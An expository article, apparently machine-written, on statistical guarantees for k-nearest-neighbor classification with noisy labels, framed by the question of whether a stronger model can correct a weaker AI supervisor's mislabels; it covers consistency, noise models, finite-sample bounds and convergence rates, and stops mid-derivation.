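# Nearest-neighbor classification with noisy labels: what the statistical theory guarantees, and whether it applies to weak AI supervisors

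## What does a nearest-neighbor vote estimate, and what is label noise?

Nearest-neighbor classification labels a new input x by finding the k stored inputs closest to x and returning the label that most of them have. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges introduced the method in 1951. It needs no training beyond storing the data, but its answers depend entirely on the stored labels, and in most real datasets some of those labels are wrong. Statisticians call this label noise. It also arises when a weaker AI model labels the data from which a stronger one learns, because some of the weaker model's labels are mistaken. If a vote among similar inputs, with similarity measured in the stronger model's internal representations, could correct those mistakes, the stronger model might end up more accurate than its supervisor.

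### The vote as a local average

The theory is simplest with two classes, 0 and 1. The training data are n pairs of an input and a label, drawn independently from the same distribution. Distance is usually Euclidean, and an odd k avoids tied votes. The rest of the theory depends on the regression function η(x), the probability that the true label is 1 given the input x.

Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, use the example of a student who studies x hours per week and either passes a course (1) or fails it (0). They suppose that the probability of passing is η(x) = x/(c + x) for some constant c. If c = 10, a student who studies 10 hours per week passes with probability 0.5, and one who studies 15 hours passes with probability 0.6.

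Now suppose that nobody knows this formula and that there is only a list of past students. A new student studies 15 hours. The five nearest students on the list might look like this:

| Hours of study | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| η at that input | 0.565 | 0.583 | 0.600 | 0.615 | 0.643 |
| Label | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Three of the five passed, so the share of 1-votes is 0.6 and the rule predicts a pass. That share is the average of the five labels. Each label is 1 with probability η at its own input, so the expected share is the average of the five η values. That average is 0.601, very close to η(15) = 0.600. A neighbor vote estimates the regression function in this sense.

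(That the observed share also came out at 0.6 is luck. With five voters its standard deviation is about 0.22, and nearly a third of the time another five students with the same hours would produce a majority of fails.)

The estimate can be wrong for two reasons. One is chance, which matters less with more voters because the standard deviation of the share is at most 1/(2√k). The other is that the neighbors are not at x, and more voters make this worse because the extra ones come from further away. If everyone votes, for example, and the population is spread evenly between 0 and 40 hours, the share settles near 0.60 for every query. The rule then predicts a pass even for a student who studies 5 hours and has a one in three chance of passing.

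Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014), in *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, express the trade-off in terms of probability instead of distance. The k neighbors fill a ball around x that contains roughly a fraction k/n of the population, and the vote has a spread of about 1/√k. The prediction at x is reliable if the average of η over that ball is on the same side of 1/2 as η(x) and differs from 1/2 by more than the spread.

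### The best possible classifier

Someone who knew η would predict 1 wherever η(x) exceeds 1/2 and 0 elsewhere. This rule is the Bayes classifier, and no rule that sees only x has a lower error rate. At an input where η = 0.6, it predicts 1 and is wrong 40% of the time. Its overall error rate, written L*, is the average over inputs of the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x). For students spread evenly between 0 and 40 hours, L* is 30.6%. If every student studied exactly 10 hours, L* would be 50%, since study time, the only measurement available, would then carry no information.

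Because L* is a floor, the natural measure of a classifier is its excess risk, the amount by which its error rate exceeds L*. There is an exact formula for this. At an input where η = 0.6, switching from the better prediction to the worse one raises the error probability from 0.4 to 0.6, a cost of 0.2. In general the cost is |2η(x) − 1|, or twice the margin, where the margin is the distance of η(x) from 1/2. The excess risk is therefore

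excess risk = E[ |2η(X) − 1| · 1{the classifier differs from the Bayes classifier at X} ],

where E is the average over inputs X and the second factor is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise.

Choosing the wrong class at an input where η is close to 1/2 therefore raises the error rate only slightly. A classifier based on an estimate of η also only needs to put the estimate on the correct side of 1/2. If η is 0.95, an estimate of 0.51 is far off but still gives the right classification. This is why it is possible to learn from wrong labels, even though they nearly always distort the estimate.

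A rule is consistent if its expected excess risk goes to zero as the training set grows. It is universally consistent if this happens for every distribution of inputs and labels.

### One neighbor, and many

The rule with k = 1 is in general not consistent. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart found its limit in 1967. As the data become dense, the nearest neighbor of x moves so close to x that its label is effectively a second, independent draw from the same η(x). The rule errs when the two draws differ, which has probability 2η(x)(1 − η(x)). So the error rate of the single-neighbor rule tends to

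E[2η(X)(1 − η(X))] ≤ 2L*(1 − L*) ≤ 2L*.

With unlimited data, the error rate of the single-nearest-neighbor rule is therefore at most twice the best possible rate. For the evenly spread students, its error rate would be 40.5%, compared with 30.6% for the Bayes classifier. Cover and Hart's proof required some continuity of η, but Devroye and colleagues give the result for any distribution.

k has to grow to remove the gap. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that if k → ∞ and k/n → 0, the expected error rate of the k-nearest-neighbor rule tends to L* for every distribution on Euclidean space. This was the first proof that any rule has this property, called universal consistency. Taking k near √n satisfies both conditions, which means about 100 voters from 10,000 examples, or 1,000 from a million.

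Each condition controls one source of error in the vote. Since k → ∞, each label's weight shrinks to zero and the chance error averages out. Since k/n → 0, the voters close in on x, because any ball around x, however small, that contains a positive share of the population will eventually hold more than k training points. But if η is very irregular, even close neighbors can have very different values of η. Stone's proof handles this by replacing η with a continuous function that differs from it only slightly on average. This works as long as the few inputs where the two functions differ a lot don't receive too much weight in the votes. They can't, because in d dimensions one point can be among the k nearest neighbors of at most k·γ others, where γ depends only on d (it is below 4.87 to the power d).

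The theorem is very general, but it gives no rate of convergence. Devroye and colleagues stress that no rule has a guaranteed rate over all distributions, so any claim about how much data is enough must assume something about η and about the inputs. The restriction to Euclidean space matters less, because Chaudhuri and Dasgupta extended universal consistency to a wider range of metric spaces. *Universal Consistency of the k-NN Rule in Metric Spaces and Nagata Dimension* (Collins, Kumari and Pestov, 2020) gives a direct proof in Stone's style for spaces that satisfy a condition due to Jun-iti Nagata. Roughly, that condition limits how many points can share a nearest neighbor, as Stone's geometric fact does in Euclidean space.

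### Two different things called noise

So far every label has been correct. The students' outcomes are uncertain given their hours of study, but every student recorded as passing did pass. People often call this uncertainty noise too, and it is easy to confuse with label noise.

A second student example from Devroye and colleagues shows why classes can overlap. A student passes exactly when T + B + E is below 7, where T is hours of television, B is beers per day and E is an intangible quantity that covers laziness and learning difficulties. The three are independent, each with an exponential distribution of mean 1. Someone who could measure all three would never make an error, but E is not measurable. The Bayes classifier errs 2.00% of the time with T and B, 2.24% with T alone and 2.96% with no measurements. The classes overlap because the input omits E. Better measurements would reduce the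 resulting error, but rechecking the grades would not.

Label noise is an error in the recorded label, as when a student passed but the office entered a fail. Checking the grades would correct it. Overlap, by contrast, is a property of η and so part of what the classifier is supposed to learn. The terminology is confusing because "noise" doesn't always refer to wrong labels. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) is about wrong labels, but it uses a "geometric noise exponent" that describes how the inputs lie around the class boundary when all the labels are right.

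The noisy data alone cannot separate recording errors from real variation in the labels. Suppose that 70% of the recorded labels near some x are 1. Either η(x) = 0.7 and the records are perfect, or η(x) = 1 and the office got 30% of them wrong. The inputs and recorded labels are the same evidence in both cases, so a learner needs an outside assumption or some verified labels to choose between them.

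### Three models of wrong labels

In Cannings and colleagues' setup, each example has an input X, a true label Y, and a recorded, noisy label Ỹ. The learner sees X and Ỹ. Examples are independent of one another. The flip rate ρ0(x) is the probability that a true 0 at input x is recorded as a 1, and ρ1(x) is the probability that a true 1 is recorded as a 0. The standard noise models differ in what these rates may depend on.

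Symmetric noise flips every label with the same probability ρ, whatever the example or its true label. For example, a clerk copying results from paper forms might hit the wrong one of two keys in 2% of entries, regardless of what the form says. Cannings and colleagues call this homogeneous noise. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026), a survey of the theory, uses the older name, random classification noise.

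Class-conditional noise allows ρ0 and ρ1 to differ but keeps each constant across inputs. For example, a mail provider might record a message as spam (1) only if the recipient reports it. People rarely report mail they wanted, so ρ0 is close to zero, but they delete a lot of spam without reporting it, so ρ1 is large. This fits the model as long as every piece of spam is equally likely to go unreported.

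The flip rates probably vary with x, since some spam looks more like ordinary mail than other spam does. Noise of this kind is called input-dependent. Cannings and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose chance of mistaking a malignant tumor for a benign one depends on how malignant it looks. They also mention that labels in large datasets often come from an imperfect algorithm, and an algorithm's mistakes will usually depend on its input too.

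Each model includes the previous one as a special case, and the guarantees get weaker as the models get broader. Diochnos also covers harsher settings, such as malicious noise, in which an adversary may alter both the inputs and the labels.

### What the vote estimates when labels are wrong

A neighbor vote on noisy data averages the recorded labels, so it estimates the noisy regression function η̃(x), the probability that the recorded label is 1 given x. A record of 1 can come about in two ways. Either the true label is 1, with probability η(x), and does not flip, with probability 1 − ρ1(x); or the true label is 0, with probability 1 − η(x), and does flip, with probability ρ0(x). Adding the two gives

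η̃(x) = η(x)(1 − ρ1(x)) + (1 − η(x))ρ0(x).

For the student who studies 15 hours, η = 0.6. If the office records 20% of results wrongly, regardless of the result, then η̃ = 0.6 · 0.8 + 0.4 · 0.2 = 0.56. This is closer to 1/2 but still above it, so a large enough vote still predicts a pass. If the office instead records every fail correctly but enters 30% of passes as fails, then η̃ = 0.6 · 0.7 = 0.42, and a large enough vote predicts a fail. The second case has fewer wrong records at that input (18% compared with 20%), but it changes the prediction because all the errors turn passes into fails.

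More data will not fix the second case. Stone's theorem holds for every distribution of inputs and labels, including the distribution of inputs and *noisy* labels. The vote is therefore consistent for the noisy labels, so as n grows it approaches the rule that picks the most probable noisy label at every input. That rule may not be the best one for the true labels. Cannings and colleagues show that a vote on noisy data has vanishing excess risk on true labels under two conditions. The most probable noisy label must equal the most probable true label at almost every input where η(x) ≠ 1/2, and the noisy labels must almost never be equally probable where the true ones are not. In the disagreement region, where the most probable noisy and true labels differ, a larger training set makes the vote more likely to pick the wrong label.

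All of this assumes that accuracy means accuracy on true labels. Diochnos calls the error rate against the truth the risk, and the error rate against labels that may be faulty the disagreement rate. A test set labeled by the same office as the training set measures only the disagreement rate. Under symmetric noise, a classifier with true error rate R disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)R, so with ρ = 0.2 a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time appears to be wrong 23% of the time. That is far too high, but better classifiers still score better. With the lost pass slips, even the ranking can reverse. For students who study 15 hours, predicting a fail matches 58% of the records but only 40% of the actual results.

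Gábor Lugosi worked on this problem early on, in his 1992 paper "Learning with an unreliable teacher". His book with Devroye and Györfi includes a version of his result as an exercise called "A lying teacher". Let the flip rates be constants ρ0 and ρ1, both below 1/2, and take the classifier that always picks the most probable noisy label, which is where a consistent vote ends up with unlimited data. Its error rate on true labels is at most

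L* · (1 + 2|ρ0 − ρ1| / (1 − 2·max(ρ0, ρ1))).

If the rates are equal, the extra term is zero and the classifier is as good as the Bayes classifier. With rates of 10% and 20%, it makes at most a third more errors than the Bayes classifier. The bound is also proportional to L*, which is zero when the classes do not overlap. In that case even unequal flip rates add no errors in the limit, provided that both are below one half.

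## Why does a majority vote survive random errors when a single neighbor does not?

Take a neighborhood in which every student truly failed, and suppose that the office records each result wrongly with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The single-neighbor rule repeats whatever label it finds, so it is wrong 30% of the time. A vote of five is wrong only if at least three of the labels have flipped. By the binomial distribution, exactly three flip with probability 0.132, four with probability 0.028 and all five with probability 0.002, which adds up to 0.163. The same sum for other numbers of voters and other flip rates ρ gives these chances of a wrong vote:

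| Voters k | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.45 | ρ = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.450 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 0.009 | 0.058 | 0.163 | 0.317 | 0.407 | 0.683 |
| 15 | < 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.050 | 0.213 | 0.346 | 0.787 |
| 51 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.074 | 0.236 | 0.926 |
| 101 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.156 | 0.979 |

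As the number of neighbors k grows, the expected lead of the correct label grows in proportion to k, while the random variation in the count grows only like √k. Among 101 labels with a flip rate of 0.3, about 30 are wrong on average, with a standard deviation of 4.6. A wrong majority requires at least 51 wrong labels, which is 4.5 standard deviations above the average. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), an overview of the field, has a similar example in which a tenth of the training labels are −1 on average and the rest are +1. Using one neighbor returns −1 for a tenth of all queries. With 100 neighbors, the chance that at least 51 are labeled −1 and form a majority is below one in 10²⁴.

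Flip rates close to one half need far more voters. At 0.45, a vote of 101 is still wrong 16% of the time, and it takes about 500 voters to get down to 1%. Above one half the effect reverses, and each additional voter makes a wrong majority more likely. (This is the arithmetic of the jury theorem that Condorcet published in 1785: a larger jury decides better if each juror is right more often than not, and worse otherwise.)

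These figures assume that each label flips independently. If all the labels in a neighborhood flipped together, a majority vote of 101 neighbors would be wrong as often as a single neighbor.

### Noise and overlap together

In most neighborhoods the true labels are mixed too. Under symmetric noise both flip rates equal ρ, and the formula for the noisy regression function becomes

η̃(x) = η(x)(1 − ρ) + (1 − η(x))ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)η(x).

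Subtracting 1/2 from both sides gives

η̃(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2ρ)(η(x) − 1/2).

When ρ is below 1/2, the factor 1 − 2ρ is positive, so η̃(x) and η(x) are on the same side of 1/2 at every input. The most probable recorded label is therefore the most probable true label everywhere, and the disagreement region is empty. So a vote that is consistent for the noisy labels is also consistent for the true ones. Cannings and colleagues draw this conclusion with no conditions on η or the inputs beyond those of Stone's theorem.

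The noise shrinks the margin to 1 − 2ρ times its original size. For students who study 15 hours, η = 0.6, and a flip rate of 0.3 lowers η̃ to 0.54. If 101 such students vote and their records are correct, the majority wrongly predicts a fail 2% of the time. With 30% of the records flipped, the error rate rises to 21%, and bringing it below 1% takes about 1,000 voters. A vote of 101 is therefore reliable with this much label noise or this much overlap, but not with both.

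### A guarantee for finite data

Consistency describes only what happens in the limit. Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016), in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor To Random Noisy Labels*, prove a bound for any finite n. They assume that the inputs lie in the unit cube in d dimensions and that η has a limited slope, meaning that |η(x) − η(x′)| is at most S times the distance between x and x′, for some constant S. Then, for symmetric noise with ρ below 1/2 and for k ≥ 8, the expected error rate on true labels is at most

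L* + 2L*/√k + 2ρ/((1 − 2ρ)√k) + 5·max(S, √S)·√d·(k/n)^(1/(1+d)).

The first term is the Bayes classifier's error rate. The second is the error from chance variation in the vote due to class overlap, which would be present even if every label were recorded correctly. Only the third term contains the flip rate ρ. It goes to zero as k grows, whatever the value of ρ, but it is large for small k when ρ is close to 1/2. With 100 voters, it is 0.025 at ρ = 0.1, 0.15 at ρ = 0.3 and 0.9 at ρ = 0.45. The last term is the error from using neighbors that are not exactly at x, and it goes to zero if k/n does.

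To prove this, Gao and colleagues cut the cube into small equal boxes. If a query's box holds at least k training points, all k voters are within one box diagonal of the query, so the average of η over the voters differs from η(x) by at most S times that diagonal. Few queries fall in boxes with fewer points, and they count all of those as errors. For the other queries, the vote is a sum of independent coin flips, and a Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for such sums, limits the chance of a wrong majority. The factor 1/(1 − 2ρ) enters here because that chance depends on the noisy margin, while the amount a wrong majority adds to the expected error depends on the true margin, which is 1/(1 − 2ρ) times as large. Smaller boxes keep the voters closer to the query but are more likely to hold too few points, and choosing the box size that best balances these effects gives the last term.

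The bound is far too loose to predict the error rate. With a million examples, 100 voters and S = 1, the distance term is about 0.33 in two dimensions and 6.8 in ten, and a bound on an error rate is uninformative once it exceeds 1. The bound is still useful because it shows that random flips add only a term that more voters can remove.

### What one neighbor converges to

No such term exists for k = 1, because the number of voters never grows. The limiting error rate is easy to work out. By Cover and Hart's argument, with unlimited data the true labels of the query and its nearest neighbor differ with probability D = 2η(x)(1 − η(x)). The rule errs if the two true labels differ and the neighbor's record is correct, or if they agree and the record has flipped. That has probability

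D(1 − ρ) + (1 − D)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)D,

and averaging over inputs gives a limiting error rate of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)·E[2η(X)(1 − η(X))]. If the classes do not overlap, D is zero everywhere and the error rate is ρ. The rule then makes no errors of its own and reproduces those of the office. For the students spread evenly between 0 and 40 hours, a flip rate of 0.3 raises the limit from 40.5% to 46.2%, which is not much better than tossing a coin. The Bayes classifier is still at 30.6%.

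Gao and colleagues derive the same expression, plus a term for the distance to the neighbor, and simplify it. Since E[2η(1 − η)] lies between L* and 2L*, their Theorem 3 places the error rate between ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L* and ρ + (1 − 2ρ)·2L*, up to a term that shrinks like n^(−1/(d+1)). For the students this range is 42.2% to 54.5%. The upper end is loose, because the exact limit never exceeds 50%. The lower end equals L* + ρ(1 − 2L*), so the excess risk is at least ρ(1 − 2L*) however large the training set becomes. With any symmetric noise, the single-neighbor rule is therefore inconsistent unless the labels were unpredictable to begin with.

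Any other fixed k has the same problem to a lesser degree. If the classes do not overlap, the table above gives the error rates that remain with unlimited data. For example, with a flip rate of 0.3, a majority vote of 15 neighbors is wrong 5% of the time.

### The pessimistic analysis of 1997

Nearest-neighbor classifiers got a reputation for doing badly on noisy data from results for small k. In *An Average-Case Analysis of the K-Nearest Neighbor Classifier for Noisy Domains*, Okamoto and Yugami (1997) calculated expected accuracy for simple concepts defined on yes/no attributes, where an input belongs to class 1 if at least m of its relevant attributes hold. Cannings and colleagues point out that this analysis covered fairly small problems and small values of k, where noisy labels hurt the classifier badly. They present their own theorem, in which k grows with n, as a correction to that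 reputation.

The two results do not conflict. Okamoto and Yugami also found that the damage stays small if k is tuned, unless a large share of the labels is wrong. For small training sets without noise, one neighbor was often the best choice, but once they added label noise, the best k rose steadily with the number of examples, as the binomial calculation would suggest. With a small training set, k can't usefully be large, because the 50th nearest of 100 examples may be far from the query.

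Cannings and colleagues tested the vote with large k in a simulation. They drew class 0 with probability 0.9 and class 1 with probability 0.1 from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds in the plane, and flipped 30% of the training labels. They set k to half of n^(2/3), which gives 10 voters for 100 examples and 50 for 1,000. The Bayes classifier errs 7.0% of the time. The vote lost some accuracy to the noise but was fairly robust, especially for large n. Linear discriminant analysis, which fits a straight boundary from the class averages, did very well with correct labels because its assumptions matched the data exactly. With flipped labels, its error stayed above the Bayes classifier's even for large n, so symmetric noise can harm some methods. Here the flips shifted the estimated class averages and class sizes, and those distortions generally don't cancel when the classes differ in size.

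### More than two classes

With K classes, let each label stay correct with probability 1 − p and otherwise change to one of the K − 1 other classes, chosen uniformly. Write η_i for the probability that the true class is i at some input. A record of class i arises either from a true i that survived or from another class that happened to turn into i, so its probability is

η̃_i = (1 − p)η_i + (p/(K − 1))(1 − η_i) = (1 − pK/(K − 1))·η_i + p/(K − 1).

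The last term is the same for every class and drops out of comparisons:

η̃_i − η̃_j = (1 − pK/(K − 1))(η_i − η_j).

All the gaps between classes shrink by the same factor, so their ranking survives until that factor reaches zero. This happens when the noise rate p is (K − 1)/K, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. At that rate, each of the K classes, including the true one, is recorded with probability 1/K, so the recorded label carries no information. Above it, the true class is the least likely to be recorded. Kumar and Hemachandra (2026), in *A Label Noise Robust Algorithm for Graph Data using Neighborhood Label Distribution*, prove the same shrinkage for graphs, where the neighbors are the nodes linked to a given node instead of the closest points in space.

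A vote can succeed even when most of the labels are wrong, because the wrong votes can be split among many classes. With ten classes, p = 0.6, and a neighborhood where every true label is the same, fifteen neighbors cast on average six votes for the right class and one for each of the nine wrong classes.

This tolerance depends on the errors spreading evenly. Kumar and Hemachandra also study pairwise noise, in which mislabeled examples from a class always move to one particular other class, such as one that looks similar. In a neighborhood with a single true class, the right label then has a share of 1 − p and one wrong label has the whole of p, so the breakdown point is back at 1/2 however many classes there are. They trained a standard graph convolutional network, a neural network that averages information over linked nodes, on Cora, a network of scientific papers in seven subject areas.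 With 10% of the labels wrong, its accuracy was 86.1% under uniform noise and 85.1% under pairwise noise. With 40% wrong, it was 81.3% and 63.1%. A graph network is not a plain vote, but the difference is in the direction the calculation predicts. At 40% noise, the right label has a share of 0.60 in both cases, while the most common wrong label has 0.07 under uniform noise and 0.40 under pairwise noise.

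### Rules that fit every wrong label and still work

When given an input from its training data, the single-neighbor rule returns the stored label, right or wrong. A vote with large k often overrules that label, but this is not why the vote is consistent, since a rule can fit every noisy label and still be consistent.

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, let k neighbors vote with unequal weights. If t is the distance from the query to a neighbor, divided by the distance to the (k + 1)th neighbor, that neighbor's vote has weight

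w = t^(−δ), with 0 < δ < d/2,

and the estimate of η(x) is the weighted average of the k labels. The weight goes to infinity as t goes to zero. When the query reaches a stored input, that input's label outweighs all the others, so the rule fits every training label exactly. Away from the stored inputs, though, the weights are moderate and the estimate is close to an ordinary average.

The condition on δ keeps the weights from becoming too unequal. If the inputs are spread evenly around the query, a ball of relative radius t contains a fraction t^d of the neighbors, so the density of t is d·t^(d−1). The average weight is then d/(d − δ), and the average squared weight is d/(d − 2δ), which is finite exactly when δ is below d/2. Since the variance of a weighted average depends on the squared weights, k unequal votes count for about as much as k·d(d − 2δ)/(d − δ)² equal ones. In the plane with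 δ = 1/2, 100 weighted neighbors count for about 89. The effective number of voters therefore grows with k, and chance errors average out as before. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. An older rule, which Devroye and two coauthors analyzed in 1998, uses the exponent d with every training point as a voter and is also consistent.

The single-neighbor rule fails because each wrong label decides every query that is closer to its input than to any other stored input. Under the weighted rule, a wrong label changes the prediction only in a much smaller region. Suppose again that the true labels in a neighborhood are all 0, and that 30 of the 100 neighbors carry a wrong 1. With d = 2 and δ = 1/2, one of those neighbors needs a weight of about 55 to tip the vote, and it typically gets that weight only if its distance from the query is within about 1/3,000 of the neighborhood's radius.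 The 30 regions where this happens cover roughly three millionths of the neighborhood's area, while under the single-neighbor rule the wrong labels would decide about 30% of it.

These spots never disappear entirely. Belkin and colleagues prove this for any consistent rule that fits all its training labels, provided every input has some chance of a label that differs from the Bayes prediction. As n grows, the total probability of the misclassified points goes to zero, but the points come arbitrarily close to every input. A random query almost never lands on one, but someone who searches for an error near a given input will find it. Belkin and colleagues suggest this as a mechanism behind adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so that a neural network misclassifies them. The weighted rule also cannot find mistakes in its own training set, because it agrees with every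 recorded label there, whereas an ordinary vote among an example's neighbors, with the example itself left out, can contradict the recorded label.

Exact fitting also doesn't have to slow learning down. In *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?*, Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov (2018) use the same kind of weight, with an exponent below d/2, for all training points within a fixed radius of the query. They assume that η is smooth and that the density of the inputs is bounded above and away from zero. The estimate passes through every noisy label and still approaches the regression function at the best rate that any method can guarantee under these assumptions. As the training set grows, the radius has to shrink slowly enough that the number of points inside it still increases, so this rule depends on averaging over many neighbors just as the ordinary vote does.

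## How much accuracy and data do random errors cost?

A vote among a growing number of neighbors stays consistent under symmetric noise, but it needs more labels to reach the same accuracy. If each label flips with probability ρ, the vote needs about 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many examples as with correct labels, or 6.25 times as many at a flip rate of 30%. A vote at x has a chance error, which falls as the number of neighbors k grows, and a distance error, which grows as the neighbors lie further away. The factor arises because symmetric noise makes only the chance error relatively worse.

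### Smoothness, density and margin

The chance error has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√k), whatever the data look like. The distance error depends on how much η changes between x and its neighbors, so limiting it takes an assumption about η. The usual one is Hölder smoothness:

|η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖^β, with 0 < β ≤ 1,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs and L is a constant. With β = 1 this is the limited slope that Gao and colleagues assumed. A smaller β allows sharper changes over short distances.

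The distance to the neighbors depends on the density of the inputs. Many theorems assume a density lower bound, meaning the density is at least some positive constant wherever inputs occur. In d dimensions, the probability of a ball of radius r is then at least of order r^d. Since the k neighbors fill a ball with a probability of about k/n, they lie within a distance of order (k/n)^(1/d), and the distance error is at most of order (k/n)^(β/d).

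Chaudhuri and Dasgupta replace both assumptions with a single one. They argue that what matters for a neighbor vote is how much η changes over a given share of the population, and not over a given distance. Call η measure-smooth with exponent λ and constant ω if

|η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ ω·μ(x, x′)^λ,

where μ(x, x′) is the probability that a random input lies closer to x than x′ does. Hölder smoothness and the density lower bound together imply this with λ = β/d (given a reasonably shaped input region). The condition also covers discrete inputs, and data with crowded and empty regions, as long as η changes slowly where inputs are rare. For the students spread evenly between 0 and 40 hours, it holds with λ = 1 and ω = 4. The chance of passing rises by at most 0.1 per hour, and each hour contains 1/40 of the students.

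The share of hard inputs matters too. The Tsybakov margin condition caps the share of inputs with a nonzero margin below t at C·t^α, for some constant C. A larger α means fewer inputs near the class boundary. Among the students, 10.1% have a margin below 0.05 and 20.8% have one below 0.1, so the share is roughly proportional to t and α = 1. An α of 1 is typical when η crosses 1/2 with a nonzero slope. If η jumps across 1/2 and never takes values near it, the condition holds for every α.

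### When the vote at x is right

Reeve and Kabán (2019), in *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise*, prove a bound that keeps the two errors apart. Let η̂(x) be the share of 1-votes among the k neighbors of x, and suppose first that all labels are correct. If η is measure-smooth and k lies between 4·log(3/δ) + 1 and n/2, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|η̂(x) − η(x)| ≤ √(log(3/δ)/(2k)) + ω(2k/n)^λ,

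where log is the natural logarithm.

The chance term comes from holding the inputs fixed, which makes the k labels independent coin flips. By a Chernoff bound, their average differs from its expected value, the average of η over the neighbors, by more than the chance term with probability at most 2δ/3. The distance term comes from bounding how much of the population lies in the ball reaching out to the kth neighbor. This share exceeds 2k/n with probability at most δ/3. When it doesn't, η at every neighbor is within ω(2k/n)^λ of η(x), and so is the average.

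The vote predicts the right class if η̂(x) is on the same side of 1/2 as η(x), which is certain when the margin at x is larger than the total error. A margin above the right-hand side therefore guarantees a correct vote with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million students, 5,000 voters and δ = 0.05, the chance term is 0.020 and the distance term is 0.040, so the guarantee covers every student whose margin exceeds 0.060. Those are the students who study less than 7.9 hours or more than 12.7. Between these values the vote may be wrong, but a wrong vote there raises the chance of misclassification only slightly because η is close to 1/2.

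### Symmetric noise affects only one of the two errors

The same theorem holds for noisy labels if η̃ takes the place of η. Symmetric noise shrinks the margin to 1 − 2ρ times its original size, and it shrinks the differences between inputs equally:

η̃(x) − η̃(x′) = (1 − 2ρ)(η(x) − η(x′)).

The constant ω therefore becomes (1 − 2ρ)ω, and the vote is right with probability at least 1 − δ if

(1 − 2ρ)·|η(x) − 1/2| > √(log(3/δ)/(2k)) + (1 − 2ρ)·ω(2k/n)^λ.

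Dividing both sides by 1 − 2ρ gives the condition on the true margin:

|η(x) − 1/2| > (1/(1 − 2ρ))·√(log(3/δ)/(2k)) + ω(2k/n)^λ.

The distance term is the same as with correct labels. The neighbors are just as far away, and although the noise reduces the slope that makes them misleading, it shrinks the margin in the same proportion. Only the chance term grows. For the million students with 30% of records flipped, it rises from 0.020 to 0.051, and the guarantee now covers only those who study less than 6.9 hours or more than 14.4.

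Multiplying k by 1/(1 − 2ρ)² restores the chance term to its original value. Multiplying n by the same factor keeps k/n, and therefore the distance term, unchanged. With both changes, the original guarantee holds again.

| Flip rate ρ | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels needed, relative to correct labels | 1.6 | 2.8 | 6.25 | 25 | 100 |

A million labels, 30% of them wrong, are therefore worth about 160,000 correct ones. Deleting the wrong labels would leave 700,000 correct ones, so most of the loss comes from not knowing which labels are wrong.

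### Rates of convergence

With correct labels, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta prove that measure-smoothness and the margin condition give

expected excess risk ≤ C·n^(−λ(α+1)/(2λ+1)),

for k proportional to n^(2λ/(2λ+1)) and some constant C. This k balances a chance error of order 1/√k against a distance error of order (k/n)^λ, which makes both of order n^(−λ/(2λ+1)). Call that quantity ε. The vote is unreliable only where the margin is below about ε. The share of such inputs is of order ε^α, and each mistake there costs at most about 2ε, which gives the power α + 1. Jean-Yves Audibert and Tsybakov had shown in 2007 that no method can guarantee a better rate under Hölder smoothness, a density bounded above and below, and the margin condition. With λ = β/d, the vote attains their rate.

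Symmetric noise changes neither λ nor α, so the exponent stays the same and only the constant C grows. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta also prove a lower bound, which shows that this growth doesn't come from a loose upper bound. The vote errs with at least some fixed probability wherever the margin is smaller than about 1/√k minus the distance error. Label noise changes the 1/√k in this threshold to 1/((1 − 2ρ)√k), which widens the band of unreliable inputs.

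If the margin is never below some Δ, convergence is much faster. With k set to a fixed fraction of n, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta show that the probability that the vote differs from the Bayes classifier is at most 2e^(−cn), where c is proportional to Δ^(2+1/λ)/ω^(1/λ). Symmetric noise multiplies both Δ and ω by 1 − 2ρ, which multiplies c by (1 − 2ρ)², so the number of labels needed for a given bound again rises by the factor in the table. The best fraction k/n doesn't change, because it depends only on the ratio of Δ to ω.

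### The cost in excess risk

Cannings and colleagues go beyond rates and work out the leading terms of the excess risk. For a constant flip rate below 1/2, their Theorem 3 gives

excess risk = B₁/(k(1 − 2ρ)²) + B₂(k/n)^(4/d) + smaller terms,

where B₁ and B₂ depend on η and the density of the inputs near the class boundary, but not on ρ. The first term comes from chance and the second from distance. The noise multiplies the chance term, which they call the variance term, by (1 − 2ρ)^(−2) and leaves the leading distance term unchanged.

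The square arises because noise makes mistakes both more common and more serious. A vote among k neighbors is unreliable where the noisy margin is below about 1/√k, which means the true margin is below about 1/((1 − 2ρ)√k). This band is wider than it would be without noise by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ). The true margins inside it are larger by the same factor, so each mistake adds more to the excess error.

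The exponent 4/d reflects a stronger smoothness assumption than before. Cannings and colleagues assume that η and the density have two well-behaved derivatives near the boundary. If η rises steadily across a neighborhood of even density, the neighbors on the high side cancel those on the low side. Only the effect of curvature and uneven density remains, and it grows with the square of the distance to the neighbors.

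The full expansion requires at least five dimensions, a nonzero slope of η at the boundary, and inputs that rarely lie very far from the origin (in five dimensions, ‖X‖ must have a finite moment of order above 20). In four dimensions or fewer, the result gives the same chance term but only a bound on the size of the distance term.

Take d = 5 and ρ = 0.3. Minimizing the sum of the two terms over k gives a best k proportional to

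n^(4/(d+4)) · (1 − 2ρ)^(−2d/(d+4)).

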